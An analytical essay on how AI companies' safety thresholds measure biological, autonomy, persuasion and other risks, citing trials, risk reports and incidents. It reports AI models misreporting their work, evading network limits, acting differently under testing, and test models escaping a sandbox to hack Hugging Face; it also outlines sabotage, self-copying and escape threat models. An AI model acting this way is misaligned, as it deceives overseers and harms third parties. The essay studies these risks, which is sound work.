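METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The result didn't show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The research group Active Site tested this that summer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teaching except on safety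 and a short course on using AI. They tried five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges didn't know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help somewhat with smaller steps. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group's opinion of the models worsened over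 the weeks.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect and fairly good evidence against a very large one, at least for those models and users.

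The trial may have overstated the help a real attacker would get, because the researchers provided the laboratory, left out the acquisition of materials and split the work into separate, sometimes simplified tasks. It may also have understated that help, because participants could work only in the study's sessions, which came to 156 hours per participant, while a determined attacker might spend years. Many participants also used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though so much in this field depends on how things look.

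### Bad hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check whether hands-on skill was the barrier in the trial, as many people had concluded. They looked at one task that begins with a choice people can work out entirely at a computer. In the original coding, 56 participants in the model group had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had the right choice and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

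The models caused much of this by often giving wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, think a new trial could find more uplift. They can't show that the people who chose wrongly would otherwise have succeeded, or that better advice in a transcript would lead to a completed experiment. But their analysis makes it harder to attribute the trial's results to human clumsiness, which models might never fix.

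There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable public laboratory trial with 2026 models, which limits what the old result can show about risk today. Some of it still applies, though. The participants had o3, which had beaten 94% of experts at troubleshooting, and nearly all of them still failed to finish. A very high score on questions is therefore not enough to infer success in a laboratory, whichever model is used. The trial also gives later researchers a baseline success rate without AI and a record of where novices get stuck.

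Even if models had a larger effect on laboratory work, success in a laboratory would not necessarily lead to an outbreak. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. A less than proportional rise makes sense, since an attacker can fail at many steps where a model doesn't help. These estimates are guesses, though. Before the trial's results came out, experts and experienced forecasters had expected models to raise completion of the core tasks from 12% to 27%.

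### How much protection does inexperience give?

The sceptical argument predates chatbots. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past weapons programmes struggled because much of the knowledge they needed was *tacit*, meaning that people and teams gained it through experience and couldn't easily pass it on in writing. If she is right, a chatbot mostly supplies written knowledge, which was never scarce. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research on AI and biological risk, described it as early and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of the time.

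Ho and Berg agree that the companies' tests mostly leave out physical skill and access to laboratories, but they suspect the objection about physical skill is overstated. Virologists don't seem to treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles. Some so-called tacit knowledge is also advice that isn't written down anywhere easy to find, and models can be good at supplying it.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make this point more strongly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio. They divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and they mention the roughly 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who enter the synthetic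 biology competition iGEM each year.

The laboratory trial gives mixed evidence. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. But only nine of 153 people finished the core work in eight weeks, fewer than we would expect if basic skills were all that mattered. The iGEM example is also weaker than it looks, because its students work in teams and learn from one another, unlike someone working alone and in secret.

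Any protection that inexperience gives now may not last. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. People still prepared supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Even so, the person requesting an experiment needs less skill than before, and a test of novices' hands-on skills would miss this change.

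### Acting without proof

Better tests alone won't settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. A sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that a model enables an attack, but if a company waits for that evidence, it may come from an epidemic that the company can't undo. Ho and Berg accept much of the criticism of the tests and still conclude that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating stronger safeguards in May 2025, because nobody could rule out the danger.

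Timing is another reason to act early. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the eight weeks were over. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

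Precaution has drawbacks, though they are much smaller than the harm of an epidemic. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and access controls take up their time. Precaution can also give labs less reason to keep measuring the risk. Anthropic now applies CB-1 protections by default to its most capable public models, so it has focused on improving its CB-2 tests and left its CB-1 tests largely unchanged. That is a sensible use of staff. But because the protections are on by default, the CB-1 threshold now does little to separate models that need them from models that don't, and a reassuring laboratory result probably wouldn't change how Anthropic treats its next model.

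### Compared with what?

The thresholds also need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's example baseline for well-resourced teams is the best models available in 2023.

In an invented example, 4 of 100 novices can finish a task with 2021 tools, 8 with the best models of 2023 and 12 with a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools but raises it by only half compared with the 2023 models. If a company regarded a doubling as meaningful help, the new model would cross its threshold against the 2021 baseline but not against the 2023 one, although 12 novices succeed with it in either case.

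The 2021 baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added in total. The 2023 baseline might be fair if the early chatbots can no longer be withdrawn, but it makes the total look smaller. Both are hard to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on both the devices and the network to create a group without them, and four of its 76 members still reported occasional use. That group also had the internet of 2025, with four more years of videos and guides than OpenAI's baseline. A trial can now only approximate 2021, so a company that uses that year has to estimate part of the comparison.

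### Unlike weapons under one name

CBRN weapons differ in ways that matter for these tests. A contagious pathogen multiplies, so a small amount could in principle start an epidemic, whereas the number of victims of a chemical agent depends heavily on how much of it an attacker can make and deliver. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is often getting the radioactive or fissile material. The same help with laboratory technique could therefore matter a great deal for one of these weapons and hardly at all for another.

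A single finding about "chemical and biological capability" can hide a large difference between the two, as it would have for the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. The sect had money, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill, and it tried both kinds of weapon. Its nerve agent killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

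Companies mostly test the biological part of these thresholds. All five automated weapons tests in the Opus 4.8 card concern biology, and Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical weapons test with outside experts on that model. It inferred from the biological scores and one organic chemistry test that the chemical risk was no greater than for Mythos Preview. Chemical testers had found that Mythos Preview saved time with the scientific literature but made mistakes that would lead to failure. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and none has a title about chemical weapons.

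There are decent reasons to emphasize biology. Biological weapons could cause far more deaths, expert testers are scarce, and protections adopted because of biology can also cover chemistry. Anthropic, for example, monitors for chemical risks and blocks the clearest chemical weapons content regardless of the biological results. But chemical attacks may be easier. Skill in one field also doesn't guarantee skill in the other, which is a particular problem for OpenAI because it uses biological results as the indicator for both.

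## How well do the autonomy thresholds track loss of control?

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Researchers have no experiment for it like the ones for biological weapons, in which they put novices in a laboratory and count how many succeed. Companies therefore test for abilities that a model would probably need before loss of control could happen, and Anthropic has changed its mind about which abilities those are.

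### From copying itself to doing research

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic looked for early signs that a model could survive and copy itself. A model that could move to other computers and pay for them would be hard to shut down. The benchmark was a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the original placeholder tasks with ones it considered stronger. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

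Anthropic then turned to models' ability to do AI research. By March 2025 it had one threshold for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and another for models that could dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems. When it rewrote the framework in February 2026, it described this acceleration as two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace happening in one year.

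The newer thresholds are less directly tied to loss of control. A model that has copied itself onto computers nobody can find is already partly out of control, but a model that does a junior researcher's job leads to loss of control only if something else goes wrong. Anthropic explained in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that models might develop dangerous goals while doing most of the research on their successors, and that humanity might then lose control of civilisation. Anthropic also worries that an authoritarian government could use rapid AI progress to build a lasting lead over the rest of the world. That could happen even with obedient models, so the AI research threshold covers two different dangers.

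It is reasonable for the thresholds to sit some distance from the harm, because a warning isn't much use once a model has escaped. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a possible early warning of a far more extreme feedback loop, in which the effective scale of AI grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. But this warning only helps if people can tell when the pace has doubled.

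### Twice the progress or twice the productivity

"Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

For example, suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year on a capability index, 6 from new computing power and 6 from better research. Suppose also that the research gains rise in proportion to researchers' productivity.

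| Invented case | From computing | From research | Total | Productivity doubled? | Progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI assistance | 6 | 6 | 12 | | |
| Researchers twice as productive | 6 | 12 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Researchers three times as productive | 6 | 18 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Three times as much new computing | 18 | 6 | 24 | No | Yes, but not through automation |

If researchers become twice as productive, the company has crossed the threshold on one reading but not the other. Aggregate progress is probably the better measure of danger, since oversight has to keep up with what models can do. It also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic considered the clarification minor and may have meant aggregate progress all along, but for anyone who had read the threshold the other way, the productivity gain needed in this example rose from two times to three.

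Estimates differ on how much staff productivity must rise to double overall progress. Tokenfeed reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, and that the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Anthropic estimated that productivity gains would double overall progress only if they were roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and expects that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around eight. If "productivity" in the survey means speed of work, a fourfold gain is a tenth of the way to the threshold by Anthropic's estimate and most of the way there by Redwood's.

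Making engineers faster doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because other work can hold them up. Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code took half of everyone's time and became ten times faster while nothing else changed, the whole job would take 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

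The aggregate reading also requires someone to work out why progress sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months on one capability index. Anthropic believes that AI assistance did not cause that jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Both could well be right, but outsiders can't see what caused the jump.

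### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word it

OpenAI bases its High level on productivity: a model reaches it when its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. One of the two ways to reach its Critical level is based on the pace of progress. In November 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement.

OpenAI's Critical level may also be further from Anthropic's threshold than a comparison of their multipliers indicates. OpenAI requires a fivefold speed-up over the pace of 2024, while Anthropic requires a doubling of the pace of 2018 to 2024. Todd notes that the research organisation Epoch AI believes a faster trend began in early 2024. If so, OpenAI is multiplying a larger baseline.

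A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level only once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially. The company therefore can't be sure that a model has reached the level until progress has already accelerated, although it sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to get some warning. It also expects any acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, not from one model alone. That expectation is sensible, but it limits what a company can learn by testing a single model.

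The two companies' thresholds for replacing researchers also differ on cost. Google DeepMind requires AI labour to cost about the same as human labour, while Anthropic allows it to cost up to five times as much. A system that could replace a company's whole research staff at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google DeepMind's.

### How companies judge whether a model has crossed

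Anthropic used to rely partly on suites of automated research tasks to decide whether a model had reached the autonomy threshold. By early 2026, its models had beaten the best human scores on many of these tasks. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that concluding this about a model was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has since stopped using the task suites for this decision.

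METR meant its *time horizon* to be harder for models to outgrow. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on each task, gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *s* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *s* is 1, the model completes half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can leave the model alone for 12 hours and rely on the result.

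BestHub's *Anthropic Warns* gives task lengths of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The length doubled about every four months between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so the best current figure is probably much higher. It is also harder to measure, because testers have to time people on enough tasks that each take days or weeks, which is slow and expensive.

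For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a newer test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of internal problems that staff have since solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, and it estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. thezvi lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. These scores suggest a clear gap, but the 85% mark is a judgement too, and a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements.

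Anthropic also collects examples of models falling short of human researchers. For Claude Opus 4.8, it published five, which staff had flagged by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, a user asked Claude to watch some proposed code changes until they passed their automatic checks. Claude repeatedly reported that it was watching when nothing was running. It then wrote itself a rule about this and broke it several times. That is good evidence that the model couldn't replace a senior engineer. But anyone who searches thousands of sessions for failures will find some, and there was no matching sample of employees' mistakes. Anthropic also acknowledges that these examples address only half of the threshold, since a model with major weaknesses might still speed research up dramatically.

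Staff surveys address the other half, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

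Outside reviewers have questioned Anthropic's assessments of automated research. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In August the company acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold on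 the basis of expected future models.

METR had wide access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the answer was still unclear. METR explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

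### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic tried a more direct measure. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

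A rise that steep is unlikely to be noise, but it is hard to interpret. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lead 100 projects a year with or without Claude, and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is 35 of 135, or 26%, although it has not replaced anyone. If Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 projects, its share would be the same, but people would no longer directly lead about a quarter of the company's research.

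Companies can also use measures more closely related to control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that existing data may not show whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research, and suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well people oversee AI agents and of the share of research that AI performs. The oversight measure is probably the more important of the two for loss of control. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all such evidence depends on what companies choose to release. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

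### Ability and disposition

Research tests measure what a model can do, but loss of control also depends on the model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong research model attempts sabotage once in a million important tasks and gets away with it 10% of the time. A weaker model attempts it once in a thousand and gets away with it 1% of the time. Over a million tasks, the strong model would succeed 0.1 times on average and the weaker one 10 times. The weaker model is a hundred times as dangerous in this respect, though only the strong one would come near an AI research threshold.

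Something similar happens with real models on a small scale. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 below its AI research threshold, yet in rare cases during internal use the model tried to get around network restrictions to complete a user's task. Google DeepMind partly allows for this. Its threshold for stealth and situational awareness is based on ability, but when a model reaches that threshold, the company can accept the risk if it finds the model very unlikely to have the necessary dispositions.

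Anthropic assesses misalignment as a separate category. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, divides the risk into whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It considers six pathways. A model could do deliberately poor work across safety research, undermine particular safety projects, plant flaws in code to help later misaligned models, poison later models' training data, run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or escape to outside computers. Self-copying, the worry in 2023, is therefore still included, as part of a larger threat model. For Opus 4.8, which the public can use, Anthropic added sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments to the pathways.

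Misalignment is much closer to loss of control than the pace of research is, but it is also harder to test for. In August 2026 Anthropic defined a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). Fully understanding a computation might require tools that don't exist yet, so Anthropic has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of whether a model can keep secrets and reviews of how staff have used it.

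Anthropic reports the result as a verbal rating, which for Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised the overall rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and had also changed its February rating to "low". thezvi objects that these labels have no strict definitions, which makes it hard to tell how much worse things had become. The category also excludes honest mistakes, and thezvi points out that a careless model could produce a misaligned one, for example by training a successor badly. METR also reviewed this part of the August assessment, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document.

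xAI chose something far easier to check. In its August 2025 framework, it made a dishonesty rate below 50% on a public benchmark called MASK its criterion for release with respect to loss of control. MASK compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally. Anyone with access to the model can run the test, and the pass mark leaves no room for argument. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and so could one that never lied but quietly disabled its monitoring. Anthropic also ran MASK on Opus 4.8, and grouped it with tests of honesty and factual accuracy. That seems a better description of what the benchmark measures.

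### Do alignment tests measure alignment?

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If they behave better when they do, good results will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use, and even a large set of tests may have poor construct validity. Anthropic found more signs of such recognition in Opus 4.8 than in earlier models, along with more reasoning about how a grader would judge the model's answers.

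Anthropic still thinks this probably didn't significantly undermine its conclusions. Staff saw little concerning behaviour in real work, and some audits used material from real coding sessions, which the model could not reliably tell apart from ordinary use. When researchers altered the model so that the audits seemed more realistic to it, deception and cooperation with misuse increased modestly, but self-preservation and power-seeking did not. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that Opus 4.8 is hiding a consistent plan to seize power, but it's less reassuring about the honesty scores, since the model became somewhat less honest. Models can also mistake real situations for simulations. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on the real internet while stating that it believed it was in a simulation.

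Real use is better evidence than a test, but it can't rule out rare behaviour. If staff carefully checked 10,000 sessions and found no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that ran a million similar sessions a day would commit sabotage in about 300 of them. Sabotage might also be more likely in the sessions that staff didn't check.

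Anthropic's monitoring also relies heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. Opus 4.8 is bad at controlling this text when told to, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the model couldn't easily use it to conceal a plan. But this evidence only concerns deliberate concealment, and a model could also be influenced by something that never appears in the text. Anthropic found internal signs of attention to grading in many more training episodes than were apparent from the written reasoning.

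Finally, other Claude models did much of the judging. An earlier version, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training records and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed its constitution. Anthropic checked whether its judge favoured work labelled as Claude's and concluded that any such bias had little effect on the scores. That check would not reveal a mistake that both models make because their training was similar. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, which helps, but their tests covered much less than Anthropic's own audit.

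## Which harms fall outside the categories?

Many reported harms from AI, including deaths, don't involve weapons or loss of control, and the labs' categories cover few of them. OpenAI also removed a category it used to track.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomy. A model rated "Low" was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one rated "Medium" was as persuasive as ordinary human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant as effective as "a country-wide change agent", and "Critical" meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*.

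OpenAI argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as tracing where content came from. It planned to address the rest by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were "still a contested issue".

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Its tests for manipulation include studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators also lists manipulation but describes no capability levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before.

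Two sets of experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this disagreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far their agreement moved, compared with the change after a non-political chat.

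| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. But its effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the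 researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later.

These models are clearly past OpenAI's old Medium level. It's much harder to tell whether they reach High, because a national campaigner's influence depends on audience size as well as skill.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the secret instructions would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too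 small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue for basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations. But a lack of opportunities can't fully explain how little the covert chatbot persuaded users, because those whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of its arguments and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

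OpenAI's position looks better after this experiment than it did in 2025. A test of persuasive ability before release would have measured something like the 21-point effect, while the effect in ordinary use was closer to 1 point. To shift the average by one point through open persuasion, a company would need about 5% of voters to have a persuasive conversation with its model. Requests for a voting recommendation made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Google DeepMind's studies of human participants could also overstate the effect in ordinary use if they pay people to sit through a persuasive conversation.

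That supports measuring how often persuasion reaches people, as Velez and colleagues recommend, and OpenAI could do that inside a framework as easily as outside one. They also deliberately restrained their instructions to the chatbot, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive. The concern in their experiment is whoever writes those instructions. A usage policy restricts customers, so it offers little protection if the company itself decides to influence an election. Outside auditors could offer more protection, since covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies.

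### Self-harm and emotional dependence

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

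These figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may get useful help from one. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would have to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial with 981 participants, which OpenAI helped run. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

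Lawsuits give more detail about individual cases, though from one side. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Megan Garcia brought a similar case in 2024 against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, but the settlements don't establish what caused the deaths.

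A capability threshold would be a poor way to catch this harm, even with a lower bar for severity, because a chatbot can deepen someone's despair without any dangerous new skill, just by being warm, always available and too ready to agree. On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. The updated model was presumably at least as capable, so the harm depends more on how a company trains a model to behave than on what the model can do. A company can also build a popular companion without training one of the world's most capable models, and Character.AI wasn't among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI rated.

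### Sexualised images from Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had made 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

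The risk framework that xAI published in August 2025 had two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, xAI was concerned with catastrophes such as mass violence, weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, so the category missed images that undress a stranger, even though making them is plainly malicious. Other companies' frameworks would have missed the images too. OpenAI sets a lower bar in its document for regulators than in its Preparedness Framework, but its example is still more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Even 3 million of Grok's images would add nothing to a count of deaths or property damage.

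There is a reasonable case for leaving this harm out. Sexual images of children are already illegal in most countries, and many have laws against faking intimate images of adults. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations within weeks, using laws unrelated to frontier AI. People could also see the danger without a new threat model. The omission matters mainly if the company has no other effective process for preventing the harm.

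### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Many of the test's tasks seemed impossible, and the models were largely looking for ways to cheat.

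OpenAI had a category for this danger. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But for High cyber capability, OpenAI required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment". The framework treats testing as a way to discover danger, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse. This makes sense as measurement, but a company may then be testing a model's most dangerous abilities with some of its usual protections off.

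When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal setup, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

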